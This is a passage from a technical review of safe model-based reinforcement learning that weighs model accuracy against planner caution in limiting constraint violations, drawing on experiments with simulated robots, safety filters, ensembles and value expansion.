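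The next test used a simulated cheetah with a speed limit, over 100 training episodes:

| Weight $\kappa$ | Final return | Final cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |

With $\kappa=0$, the planner still applied the limit to its predicted cost, but the real cost ended 30% above the limit. The model evidently underestimated the cost of the plans that the planner chose. A more accurate model might also have closed that gap, so the ablation shows that caution can compensate for prediction error but doesn't show that the error was harmless.

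The adaptive weight caused far fewer violations than the two smallest fixed weights, but not than the larger ones, although Ma and colleagues make the claim for fixed weights in general. A fixed weight of 1 caused no violations, but its return was 25% lower. Adapting the weight mostly recovered reward that would have been lost with a conservative fixed weight.

It is also unclear how much the uncertainty estimate contributed. The cost on this task is speed, so anything that slows the robot down will reduce violations. If $u$ were about the same everywhere, the penalty would amount to a lower speed limit. The comparison needs a version with a constant margin to show whether it matters where the penalty is larger.

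In a racing game with camera images, where any skid counts as a violation, the adaptive weight cut the number of episodes with violations from 184 to 93 out of 200. A fixed weight of 1 cut that number to 30, but the car earned less than a third as much reward.

An agent can also have few violations because it has learned very little. The model-free algorithms had no violations in the first 100,000 steps on the cheetah task because they had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the speed limit.

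### Stopping rollouts when the models disagree

Another way to be cautious is to distrust the later steps of a rollout. In the method that Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) describe in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, each rollout continues only while the members of a one-step ensemble roughly agree. They measure disagreement at each step by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the members' predictions, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The rollout ends when the running total would exceed a limit $d_H$:

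$$\sum_{t=0}^{h}D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{E}(s_t,a_t)\le d_H .$$

If two ensemble members predict bell curves of the same width whose centres are one standard deviation apart, the divergence is 0.5. A rollout with that divergence at every step reaches a limit of 5 after ten steps, and one with a divergence of 0.1 per step reaches it after fifty. The algorithm also mixes in more real data when average disagreement is high.

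The researchers tested it on a simulated ant and cheetah. The ant had to keep away from walls in one task and stay inside a circular corridor in another, while the cheetah had to keep its distance from a moving object. On the wall task, the algorithm accumulated a safety cost of 18,000 before it learned a good policy that satisfied the constraint, compared with 385,000 to 527,000 for three model-free algorithms. On the cheetah task, it accumulated 58,000, compared with 100,000 to 515,000 for the model-free algorithms.

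Zanger and colleagues report that the agent kept to the constraint slightly less well than the model-free algorithms. It still accumulated less constraint cost because it needed only a tenth to a twentieth as much training data. A model can therefore reduce total violations just by shortening the learning period, even if it doesn't make each decision safer.

Their ablation on the two ant tasks replaced the disagreement limit with a fixed schedule that lengthened rollouts during training, from 3 to 15 steps or from 5 to 25. The version with the limit satisfied constraints better and earned more reward. Shorter rollouts that kept out bad predictions may explain only part of this gain. The limit may also have helped by letting rollouts run longer where the model was reliable. Short rollouts limit model error, but they make the agent rely more on its estimates of long-term value, which often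 broke down under the fixed schedules.

### Newer methods that vary caution separately

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, also add uncertainty to the predicted cost, and they combine this with a safe but conservative backup policy, such as one trained in a simulator. At each step the agent adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes its next action and then follows the backup. When the total reaches the budget, the agent switches to the backup.

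Suppose the budget is 25, the agent has used 15, and discounting is negligible. The agent keeps its new policy if the pessimistic estimate is 8, but the backup takes over if it is 12, because the estimated total of 27 exceeds the budget. The estimate includes ensemble disagreement multiplied by a weight, $\lambda_{\text{pessimism}}$.

The most useful ablation varies only this weight, on a cart-pole task where the cart must not leave a marked part of the track. A larger weight made the agent satisfy the constraint more reliably, with little loss of reward. Since the model's training method stayed the same, the improvement must come from caution. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres, the full method roughly doubled the original policy's reward over five training runs while keeping the average cost within the limit.

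A more accurate model also improves this agent's performance at a given level of safety. As the ensemble becomes more certain, the pessimistic estimate falls, and the agent can follow its own policy for longer before the backup intervenes.

Only one of these studies varied accuracy as well as caution. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) trained world models of the four-legged robot ANYmal D with multi-step losses. They always trained one model on 32-step rollouts, and cut the other's rollouts short while its ensemble's uncertainty was high. The second model's error over 160 steps was 9% lower. They then trained walking policies inside both models, with several penalties on uncertainty.

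The more accurate model made no clear difference to the policies. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap between predicted and simulated reward with both models. This result would be expected if caution matters more than accuracy, but the test is weak because the models' errors differed by only 9%, the penalty narrowed the gap partly by lowering the predicted reward, and the researchers measured how well the robot followed commands instead of how often it fell.

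*CAPSULE* (2026) provides less direct evidence. Its dynamics model is restricted to effects proportional to the action and predicts about as well as an unrestricted ensemble. But the algorithm had substantially fewer violations than its competitors, with the fewest of all on hopper. A more accurate type of model can't explain that result, though comparing whole algorithms doesn't show which component does.

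How an agent combines several cost estimates can also affect its safety and performance. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) tried three ways of combining an ensemble's estimates of long-term cost to set its training targets. Using the average worked best. Using the lowest estimate led to dangerous violations, while using the highest made the agent overestimate cost and perform worse.

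### A penalty needs a model that foresees the violation

Does all this mean that accuracy is unimportant? It can't, because a penalty has no effect on a violation that never appears in a rollout. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their theory to random dynamics that shows how quickly the problem grows. Take rewards between 0 and 1 again, and suppose that the safe action carries no risk, while the unsafe one leads to a violation within $H^*$ steps with probability $q$. The condition becomes

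$$C>\frac{1}{q\,\gamma^{H^*}}-1 .$$

An agent that plans inside a model acts on the model's value of $q$, even when the real value differs. If a fall is certain but only a tenth of the predicted rollouts include it, the required penalty for $H^*=10$ rises from 0.11 to about 10. If none of them include it, no penalty is large enough. Similarly, the lander's world models predicted only about a tenth of the crash penalty 25 steps ahead.

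So the model has to predict a fall early enough for the agent to avoid it, but it doesn't have to predict where each joint will be afterwards. SMBPO's results suggest that one-step training was good enough for this over ten steps on four simulated robots. A task with a much larger $H^*$ would be a harder test, and multi-step training might well reduce violations there.

Penalizing uncertainty partly avoids this requirement, since the agent then stays away from places where the model might be missing something. But the uncertainty has to be high where the danger is. In the navigation task of *Learning from World Feedback*, uncertainty was not high in the dangerous places, and the robot collided more often with the penalty than without it.

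An agent can also fail by being too cautious. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) tests a safety filter on a simulated car. The filter guards against every next state that is plausible under its world model, with a plausibility threshold calibrated on data. When the researchers measured plausibility by plain distance from the average prediction, the set of plausible states could include some that the car could never reach and omit some that it could. The filter then misclassified many states as safe or unsafe. A measure that accounted for the dynamics, combined with a check for unfamiliar states, avoided excessive caution.

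### Doggo: when the robot is hard to model

The requirement for accuracy is clearest on robots that are difficult to control at all. Doggo is a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk to a goal without entering hazardous areas. Latyshev and colleagues compared their method, SPOWL, with several others after 5 million steps of training:

| Method | Reward | Safety cost per episode | Safety cost per 1,000 training steps |
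|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL (world model, safe) | 19.0 | 0.3 | 28.6 |
| SafeDreamer (world model, safe) | 1.1 | 0 | 26.0 |
| TD-MPC2 (world model, no safety) | 27.9 | 72.6 | 65.9 |
| CPO (model-free, safe) | 0 | 0 | 22.4 |

SafeDreamer, an earlier world-model method, had a perfect safety record because its robot hardly got anywhere. No amount of extra caution would have helped it. It needed to predict, or at least control, its own body better before the constraint became relevant. But poor model learning can't be the whole explanation, because the model-free safe algorithms all earned nothing here either. (Latyshev and colleagues write that such algorithms do learn this task, which their own results contradict.)

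SPOWL shows that the task can now be learned. It earned about two thirds of the reward of TD-MPC2, the unconstrained method on which its world model is based, with almost no final safety cost. During training, however, its safety cost was about the same as that of the agents that learned nothing.

Even so, the world model was the weaker part of SPOWL on this task. At each step, SPOWL chooses between a plan made with the world model and an action from a learned policy. Doggo improved quickly when Latyshev and colleagues allowed only the policy, but with plans alone it did not catch up until near the end of training. The planning-only agent also had a lower safety cost at first, which they attribute to its difficulty controlling the body well enough to move in a chosen direction.

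SPOWL's training loss covers several predicted steps rather than one, so multi-step training may have contributed to its success on Doggo. Its ablations vary the safety threshold, the cost estimates and the choice between plan and policy, but not the training horizon. SPOWL also differs from SafeDreamer in architecture, planner and policy training, any of which could account for the difference in reward.

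## What happens when the planner has the true dynamics

Comparisons between whole algorithms, like those on Doggo, can't show how much of an agent's problems come from prediction error. A more direct test replaces only the learned model with the real dynamics, which on a simulated task means the simulator. Lutter and colleagues used planning with the simulator as a reference point for reward. Studies of this swap have found that exact dynamics often help less than expected and can even make an agent fail completely.

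### What an exact model can reveal

Exact dynamics have no prediction error, so if an agent hardly improves when it uses them, a better training loss would not help that algorithm much on that task. In the BarrierFormer experiments, for example, using the simulator for the training rollouts barely changed the number of collisions. The result might not hold for another planner, a harder task or a worse learned model.

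If the agent performs much better with the true dynamics, model accuracy matters. But a multi-step loss might remove only a small part of the model's error, or a part that doesn't affect the agent's decisions.

A planner with an inaccurate model can also be safer than one with the exact dynamics. The braking car stopped short of the wall when its model overestimated the stopping distance. With an exact model, it would stop right at the wall, leaving no margin for other errors.

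Giving a planner the true dynamics isolates the effect of prediction error only if nothing else changes. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares a safety filter built on a learned world model with one that has the true dynamics of a simulated car. The second filter also receives the car's true state and the true measure of how close the car is to failure, so prediction error would be only one possible cause of any difference between the two filters.

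### Exact rollouts, small gains

The most thorough tests concern value expansion, a way of using a model to estimate how good an action is. Value expansion rolls the model out for $H$ steps, adds up the rewards and uses a learned value function $V$ to estimate all the reward after that. Leaving out a bonus for varied actions, the estimate is

$$Q^H(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}+\gamma^H V(s_{t+H}).$$

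If compounding error is what limits this method, exact dynamics should make long rollouts very useful. *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (Palenicek, Lutter and Peters, 2022) tested this on five simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, swinging up a cart-pole, and moving a hopper, a walker and a half-cheetah. It used rollouts of 1 to 30 steps and compared each length with soft actor-critic (SAC), the same learning algorithm without a model.

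With exact dynamics, results on most tasks improved as rollouts lengthened to 5 or 10 steps, then levelled off. With a learned model, rollouts longer than 3 to 5 steps slowed learning on every task except the pendulum, and at 30 steps the agent could not solve half-cheetah. The paper concluded that more accurate models would make the method learn faster.

A year later, Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On the same five tasks, with nine random seeds instead of five, the learned model did about as well as the exact one, and almost every version performed best at about 5 steps. A better learned model may explain the change. If so, the performance gap between the learned and exact models depends on how good the learned model is, and a small gap here is weak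 evidence about agents with poor models.

An extended version, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024), combines the results across tasks. When the agent used rollouts to train its value function, exact dynamics raised the final return by up to about 20% compared with both SAC and the learned model. When it used them to train the policy directly, exact dynamics did not raise the final return, and the agent learned slightly faster with the learned model. On four small video games, rollouts of up to 10 steps with exact dynamics gave no benefit.

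Exact rollouts add little if the value function $V$ is already good. Palenicek and colleagues found that the average estimate was nearly the same for every rollout length, so $V$ must already have captured the average return well. Longer rollouts made the estimates much noisier, but the gains levelled off in the same way even when the researchers removed the noise with a deterministic policy or reduced it by averaging up to 30 rollouts.

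Training the policy directly passes the gradient through every step of the rollout, which can make it explode. On half-cheetah, this happened at 3 steps with the exact dynamics but not until 20 steps with the learned model. The learned network probably smooths out the abrupt forces that occur when a foot hits the ground, which makes it less accurate but easier to optimize through.

All three papers measured return but did not count constraint violations. Their results are evidence against compounding error being the main obstacle for this family of algorithms, but a value function that predicts average reward well could still be wrong about rare falls.

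### A large gap that better accuracy did not close

Palenicek and colleagues left out algorithms that train a policy on simulated data as though it were real, because they considered it obvious that a perfect model would help. Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), on which SMBPO is built, is one of these algorithms. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) gave MBPO exact dynamics on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite.

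With exact dynamics, the agent began to learn on some tasks where it had never got beyond random behaviour with a learned model. But on four of the six tasks it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC, which uses no model. Prediction error was therefore a serious problem for this agent, but other problems also held back its learning.

Could a more accurate learned model have captured part of the gain? Barkley and Fridovich-Keil varied the model's size, learning rate and training schedule on two of the tasks where the agent had failed. Some settings lowered the model's error, but none improved the policy. On two tasks with a four-legged robot, a different change worked much better. Periodically resetting the policy and value networks, without replacing the learned model, took the agent from random behaviour to well above ordinary SAC. (SAC improved with resets too, and then beat the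 model-based agent on most tasks.)

Compounding error can't explain these failures, since the rollouts were only one step long. On the hopper tasks, the typical one-step error was larger than the quantity the model was trained to predict. A multi-step loss might still have improved such a model, but it would not have added any data. Wei and colleagues note that, in theory, one-step transitions contain all the information an ideal learner needs. In a fully observed environment, a multi-step loss can therefore help only by making better use of that information.

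### Collapse with perfect predictions

Exact dynamics can also make an agent much worse. Sims, Lu and colleagues found this in agents that learn from a fixed dataset (*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). To limit compounding error, such agents usually train on short rollouts that start from recorded states. Cutting rollouts short creates what they call edge-of-reach states, which some policy can reach on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach earlier.

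Suppose a robot moves along a line by at most 1 metre per step. The recorded positions run from 0 to 10 metres, and each rollout lasts five steps. The agent can then fail as follows:

1. The robot can get as far as 15 metres, but it can pass 14 metres only on the fifth step.
2. The agent learns the value of a position from simulated steps that start there. Rollouts end after the fifth step, so no step ever starts beyond 14 metres, and the agent never trains its value estimates for that region.
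3. It uses those estimates anyway. When the fifth step goes from 13.8 to 14.6 metres, the agent sets the value at 13.8 to the reward plus the discounted value at 14.6, which is whatever the network happens to output.
4. If that output is 100 points too high and $\gamma=0.99$, the error adds 99 points to the estimate one step earlier and 96 points to the estimate four steps earlier.
5. The policy prefers actions with high estimated value, so it heads for the positions with the most inflated estimates. It never acts from those positions, so nothing corrects the estimates, and they can rise without limit.

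Every prediction of the robot's movement in this example is correct. The only errors are in the value estimates.

Sims and colleagues reproduced the failure in a similar two-dimensional task with exact dynamics and rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance rose and then collapsed, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. The agent solved the task when they corrected the values only at edge-of-reach states, which meant changing 0.4% of states during training.

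They then gave exact dynamics to agents trained on standard datasets for three simulated robots. MOBILE is a leading algorithm that penalizes uncertain predictions. Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), their own algorithm, trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate, which tends to be low where the functions have had no training. These are average scores over three datasets per robot:

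| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, exact dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, exact dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 85 | 76 | 85 | 88 |
| Hopper | 108 | 32 | 101 | 103 |
| Walker | 98 | 8 | 95 | 97 |

Replacing MOBILE's learned model with the true dynamics also reduced its uncertainty penalty to zero, because an exact model has no uncertainty. The collapse therefore doesn't show that accuracy harmed MOBILE. An agent with a learned model and no penalty also collapsed on one of the walker datasets. The penalty had evidently kept the agent away from edge-of-reach states, which tend to lie far from the data, where learned models are also uncertain.

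Sims and colleagues go further and argue that this is mainly what such penalties do on these datasets. Their best evidence is that the value estimates rose above $10^{10}$ without a penalty, even though the predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones. Model exploitation could have produced such values only if the model had predicted rewards of about $10^8$ per step. The direct evidence about penalties is weaker, since the correlation between an uncertainty penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value functions was only 0.27 to 0.49.

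RAVL allows a fairer test of accuracy because its caution doesn't depend on the dynamics model's uncertainty. Its average score across all nine datasets rose only from 94 to 96 with exact dynamics, although the researchers adjusted one of its settings for the new model. The rollouts lasted one or five steps, so prediction errors at longer horizons could have had little effect.

Lower long-horizon error could help such agents indirectly, because a model that stayed accurate to the end of an episode would remove the need to cut rollouts short. But if rollouts stay short and the value function isn't cautious, the edge-of-reach problem remains no matter how accurate the model becomes. So when an agent with a learned model collapses, as happened on the lander, the collapse alone doesn't show that prediction error caused it.

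These experiments measured return, but the same mechanism could affect a learned estimate of long-term safety cost. If an agent never trains its cost estimate on a dangerous state, the estimate could easily be too low there, and a policy chosen for low estimated cost would then head towards that state.

### A safety filter with exact and learned dynamics

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, did count violations. V-OCBF is a safety filter that changes a proposed action as little as possible. It relies on a barrier function $B$, as BarrierFormer does, and the action $a$ has to satisfy

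$$\nabla B(s)^\top\big(f(s)+g(s)\,a\big)+\kappa\big(B(s)\big)\ge0 ,$$

where $f$ describes how the state changes without any action, $g$ describes the effect of the action, and $\kappa$ sets how fast $B$ may fall. The first term is the rate at which $B$ changes, and the filter needs a dynamics model only to calculate this rate.

It learns $B$ without a model. If $\ell(s)$ is the distance to the edge of the obstacle, the ideal barrier satisfies

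$$B(s_t)=\min\big\{\ell(s_t),\;\max_{a_t}B(s_{t+1})\big\},$$

so a state is only as safe as its present clearance or the best state that can follow it, whichever is lower. V-OCBF approximates the maximum from recorded transitions by giving more weight to the safer outcomes.

In the main comparison, a simulated car drives at a fixed speed in a square arena and has to steer around a round obstacle. The measure is the percentage of episodes without a violation:

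| Source of the barrier | Dynamics at run time | Prediction error | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Exact | 0 | 99.52% |
| Recorded data | Learned | 0.015 | 98.28% |
| Recorded data | Learned, half the training | 0.029 | 97.03% |
| Recorded data | Learned, a quarter of the training | 0.045 | 96.32% |
| Learned dynamics | Learned | Not reported | 94.64% |

The car was unsafe in 0.48% of episodes with exact dynamics and in 1.72% with the learned model, more than three times as many. Tayal and colleagues describe the two results as close, and the difference is only 1.24 percentage points. They report 500 episodes and five random seeds. If each seed had 500 episodes, the car had about 12 unsafe episodes with exact dynamics and 43 with the learned model, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

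The first four rows are some of the most direct evidence that lower prediction error can reduce violations. The barrier, the proposed actions and the filter stay the same, and violations rise with every increase in error. The fully trained model had two thirds less error than the quarter-trained one and about half as many unsafe episodes. More training could also have changed the direction of the errors, which the researchers did not measure. Direction matters because the dangerous errors are those that make $B$ appear to fall more slowly than it does.

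In another of their tests, adding random noise of up to 20% of the possible steering action lowered safety only from 98.28% to 97.94%. They present this as a test of robustness to model error, but noise with an average of zero largely cancels out over many steps, while a poorly trained model can make the same mistake every time the car approaches the obstacle.

In the last row, learning the barrier through the learned dynamics more than tripled the share of unsafe episodes, from 1.72% to 5.36%. In that version, any error in a predicted next state enters the barrier's training target and can spread to earlier states. However, it also replaced V-OCBF's way of learning from recorded outcomes, so the increase can't be attributed to prediction error alone. Isolating the effect of prediction error would require training the same barrier through the exact dynamics as well.

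Tayal and colleagues blame actions outside the training data, where the learned model may be wrong. This explanation doesn't fit the car task very well, because they chose the steering actions in its training data at random from the entire permitted range.

Accuracy helps here because the filter relies on the model's estimate of the present rate of change. The filter never rolls the model out at run time, and the researchers trained the model on one-step transitions. Given the trade-off that Terver and colleagues describe, a longer training horizon could improve this model's long forecasts but raise its one-step error, which might make the car less safe.

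## Ensemble size, planner horizon and choice of metric

The safety filter of Tayal and colleagues never rolls out its model, while the planner for the Minitaur robot simulates 75 steps. Better long forecasts can't help the filter but might help the planner, so comparing such results directly is misleading. The table below summarizes the design of nine experiments. It omits the proofs for linear systems and the tests that measured only return under exact dynamics.

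The lunar lander's planning objective only partly includes the constraint. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, score each predicted step of a plan as 0.2 times the reward minus 2.5 times the probability that the episode ends. A predicted probability of 1 therefore lowers the score by as much as losing 12.5 points of reward, whether the lander crashes or lands safely. Only the predicted reward, which includes a crash penalty and a landing bonus, distinguishes the two outcomes, and the model badly underestimates the crash penalty 25 steps ahead.

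| Study | What varied | Long-horizon error measured | Ensemble size | Training horizon (steps) | Planner horizon (steps) | Constraint in objective | Violations counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Minitaur | Training horizon | Yes | 1 | 1 to 20 | 75 | Barely | No |
| Lutter and colleagues, five control tasks | Training horizon, ensemble size, time step | Yes | Varied | Varied | 19 to 125 | No | No |
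| Benechehab and colleagues, cart-pole | Training horizon, loss weights, noise | Yes | Apparently 1 | 1 to 10 | 20 | No | No |
| Smolyanskiy and Shock, lunar lander | Random seed, processor | Yes | 1 | Close to 1 | 25 | Partly | Only very low returns |
| *Learning from World Feedback*, navigation | Architecture, data, risk term | Yes | 1 or 3 | 10 | 10 | Only in risk-term tests | Yes |
| Arrafi and colleagues, racing cars | Architecture | Yes | 1 | 1 | Same for all models | Yes | Yes |
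| Chauhan and Garg, safety filter | History length, rollout length | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 to 6, in training only | Yes | Yes |
| Thomas and colleagues, four robots | Size of penalty | No | Several | 1 | 5 or 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Tayal and colleagues, safety filter | Amount of model training | No | 1 | 1 | None | Yes | Yes |

Singh's audit of the ANYmal simulator both varied the training horizon and counted violations, but every policy from a newly trained simulator failed, whichever loss Singh had used. Eight of the other studies did only one of the two, with three varying the horizon and five counting violations. Combining their results requires allowing for differences in ensembles, planners and data, each of which can hide an effect of the training loss or be mistaken for one.

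### Fewer errors or more caution

An ensemble can reduce violations by predicting better or by making the planner more cautious. Averaging improves prediction when the members make different mistakes. If each member's error has a shared part $b$ and an independent part with variance $v$, the average of $K$ predictions has an expected squared error of

$$b^2+\frac{v}{K}.$$

With $b^2=0.2$ and $v=0.8$, going from one network to five cuts the error from 1.0 to 0.36 without changing the training loss. Adding more networks does not reduce the shared part, $b^2$.

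The extra caution comes from how the planner uses the ensemble members. A planner might reject a plan whenever at least one of five members predicts a collision. If each member independently misses 20% of real collisions, all five miss a given collision only 0.03% of the time. But if each also raises a false alarm on 5% of safe plans, the planner rejects 23% of those plans. The robot collides less and moves more slowly, although no member has become more accurate.

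Multi-step training may make the ensemble members agree more, which would shrink a penalty on disagreement. The agent would then become less cautious as its model improved, so violations could stay the same or rise. A fairer test would compare the training losses using a single network, and again using ensembles of equal size with a safety margin that doesn't depend on disagreement.

Ensembles also add parameters and computation. In *Learning from World Feedback*, the three-member ensemble had 1.26 million parameters, compared with 0.42 million for one member. Estimating uncertainty with the ensemble raised computing time per episode from 1.0 to 1.4 seconds, while estimating it from repeated runs of a single network raised it to 4.2 seconds. With a fixed time limit, a robot would have to offset the added computation by testing fewer plans or planning less far ahead.

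Giving up some prediction accuracy for speed can also make sense. *LiDAR-based Crowd Navigation with Visible Edge Group Representation* (2026) reports that more accurate predictions of how groups of pedestrians move had only a marginal effect on navigation. It therefore switches to a much smaller predictor, which runs much faster and gives about the same navigation performance.

### Planning too short or too far

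A planner that simulates less time than the agent needs to stop can't use better long forecasts. The braking car needs two seconds and 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. Suppose its planner has a perfect model and a reward for speed, but plans only one second ahead. When the car is 8 m from the wall, the planner can still find a plan that avoids the wall for one second, so it doesn't brake yet. The car then hits the wall at more than 4 m/s.

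Delays lengthen the horizon the planner needs. If the brakes respond 0.3 seconds after the decision, the planner must simulate at least 2.3 seconds. $H^*$ plays a similar role in the theory of Thomas and colleagues.

A planner can use a shorter horizon if it also checks where each plan ends. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tests this with a learned terminal constraint, which rejects plans whose last state probably leads to a collision. Robots with this constraint failed less often than the others and strayed only moderately from their intended path. A planner based on distance to obstacles stayed close to the path but collided frequently. The constraint still depends on a forecast of the obstacles' motion, and the simulated obstacles violated the forecast's assumptions by turning back at the ends of the corridor.

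A longer planning horizon gives the planner more chances to exploit model errors. If each step has an independent 1% chance of offering an exploitable error, a ten-step plan has a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a fifty-step plan has a 39% chance. A planner that searches for high-scoring plans will find these errors more often than that.

Planning failures can come from the search rather than the model. Tian and colleagues added a check on candidate plans that improved two common planners on three published world models, without retraining the models. The check increased planning time by at most 3.1%, and it helped most where the original planner had most often found a solution and then lost it.

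Tuning can favour one training loss as well. Benechehab and colleagues suspect that other researchers found only short training horizons useful because they weighted every step equally. Byravan and colleagues succeeded with equal weights over ten steps in MPC, but Benechehab and colleagues point out that Byravan's group may have adapted the rest of the agent to that choice. A comparison of losses should therefore try several planner horizons with each model. In their 2022 study of compounding error, Lambert and colleagues noted that most work on MPC used 20 to 30 steps, with little testing of how the choice affected accuracy or performance.

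### What makes errors compound

The same 2022 study by Lambert and colleagues helps explain why multi-step training might matter more on some tasks than others. Among the linear systems they tested, error compounded mainly in those that were close to unstable. More random noise raised the error but didn't make it compound faster. Neither did increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81, as long as the researchers limited how strongly the variables affected one another. Extra training data made little difference beyond the first ten or so trajectories.

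A stable task is therefore a weak test of the hypothesis, because it leaves little compounding error for multi-step training to remove. An unstable task, such as controlling a robot about to fall or a car starting to skid, would be a better test.

Prediction error rose about tenfold on cart-pole, a robot arm and a simulated quadrotor when the controller chose each action from the model's predicted state instead of following the recorded actions. A wrong predicted state leads to a different action, which takes the rollout further from the recording.

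Policies trained inside a model, like those for ANYmal, face this larger error. A multi-step loss computed along recorded actions doesn't measure it, so a large improvement in that loss might come with a much smaller improvement in the rollouts that the policy learns from.

### Data from safe driving

Testing on recorded data can miss errors near a constraint. If 1% of the recorded steps are close to a crash, and a new loss doubles the squared error there but halves it everywhere else, the average still falls by almost half. If the data contains no such steps, the test doesn't measure error in that region.

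A model can be more accurate in some states than in others. In the 2022 study, one-step error fell during each trajectory as the controllers steadied the simulated robots near their targets. Data are likely to be densest near the targets on cart-pole and the quadrotor, and a safe controller keeps its robot there most of the time. In 2020, Lambert and colleagues found that a cart-pole planner whose model had learned from trips to the centre of the track did worse when they moved the goal to an off-centre position, where there was less data.

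Collecting failures deliberately would help. The real quadrotor data in the 2022 study came mostly from flights of one to five seconds that ended in a loss of control or a collision with a wall. But more data isn't always better, since adding many irrelevant random transitions slowed learning on cart-pole in the 2020 study.

### One-step likelihood and reward

The 2020 study also made the best-known case against judging a dynamics model by its predictions alone. Its methods are now old, and it measured one-step likelihood instead of long-horizon error. Likelihood is the probability density a model assigns to the next state that actually occurs, so a higher value means better prediction.

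Lambert and colleagues compared 1,000 models of cart-pole and 2,400 of half-cheetah, averaging reward over ten trials for each. They scored every model on three datasets: one from expert behaviour, one from agents still learning, and one covering the whole range of states and actions. For cart-pole, the third dataset had 16,807 ($7^5$) points, corresponding to seven values for each of the four state variables and the action.

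Models with higher likelihood on expert data tended to earn more reward, though with many exceptions. On the data covering the whole range, there was no clear relationship. A model doesn't need to be accurate everywhere to balance a pole, so accuracy in places the agent never visits is a poor predictor of its reward. Such accuracy could matter more for safety, because an agent may need accurate predictions for places it should not visit.

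Another experiment tested control after every pass through the training data, using 50 cart-pole networks of each type. With the probabilistic networks, reward peaked at a very different point in training from the best validation loss and later fell. The lunar lander runs, done six years later, showed a similar pattern.

One of their tests started from a cart-pole model that achieved a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. They then searched for changes to the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would make the reward as low as possible without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert trajectory, the planned actions looked much the same as before except around one time step.

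This proves that a model can become much less useful for control while keeping its likelihood. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the search was designed to find one. A similar search could presumably find a model that predicts recorded data well but causes the planner to steer the agent into a wall.

As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data near the best known trajectory. The weight of a data point $y$ was

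$$\omega(y)=c\,e^{-d^*(y)},$$

where $d^*(y)$ is its distance from the nearest point of an expert trajectory and $c$ is a constant. Over 100 trials, this improved control on small datasets but made results more variable on larger ones. When all the training points were too close to the expert trajectory, performance fell, because the model could not cope with small deviations. The method also requires knowing a good trajectory in advance.

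These weights could reduce safety because the model would learn least about the states that the planner most needs to recognise as dangerous. A crash is usually far from the expert trajectory, and a point at a distance of 3 gets only 5% of the weight of a point on the trajectory.

### Checking the metric against violations

Scoring whole trajectories might give a better metric. When Lambert and colleagues computed likelihood on batches from a single trajectory instead of random transitions, it followed reward more closely on both tasks. This makes sense because planners compare trajectories, and it gives some support to long-horizon metrics, although the predictions were still one step long.

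Even a sensible metric can rank finished models in the wrong order. Among three lunar lander runs that didn't collapse, the final returns were 189, 158 and 124, and the validation losses were 35.98, 34.68 and 32.75. The run with the worst loss landed best. (The run with the lowest loss used a restricted reward predictor, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

Errors measured in a model's internal representation are particularly hard to compare, because a model can lower its error by learning a representation that is easier to predict. In the extreme case, a model that turns every image into the same list of numbers predicts the next list perfectly. *VPFlow* (2026) compares world models trained to predict their next internal state with models trained to predict value. The models trained to predict state had lower state-prediction error but planned worse. On one task with camera images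 and a cube, the state-trained model's error fell almost to zero because its representation had become trivial to predict, and the agent never reached the goal.

*Learning from World Feedback* recommends testing any warning signal against real outcomes before a planner uses it. In this test, the learned collision predictor ranked a dangerous step above a safe one 97% of the time, compared with 100% for distance to the nearest obstacle and 60% for model uncertainty, which is little better than guessing. The three signals fall in the same order when ranked by their closed-loop collision rates. The perfect score for distance is unsurprising, since a collision means that the distance has become too small. Researchers could apply the same test to long forecasts by checking whether predicted collisions separate real collisions from safe outcomes.

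Counting violations directly is better still, but it takes many episodes. With the same lunar lander checkpoint, the planner of Smolyanskiy and Shock had no catastrophic landings in the first 20 episodes and three in 100.

### Weighting the errors that matter for safety

Wei and colleagues surveyed 46 papers on this mismatch between prediction and control and found that the most common remedy was to train models to reproduce value instead of every detail of the state. Models trained this way can leave out hazards. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of world-model safety that two histories may predict the same reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely.

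Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, instead derive the weights in the training loss from the safety constraints. Their algorithm, ReCORS, uses a one-step squared error in which state variable $j$ has the weight

$$w_j=\prod_i\left(\frac{|\partial \bar h_i/\partial s_j|}{|b_i|}+1\right).$$

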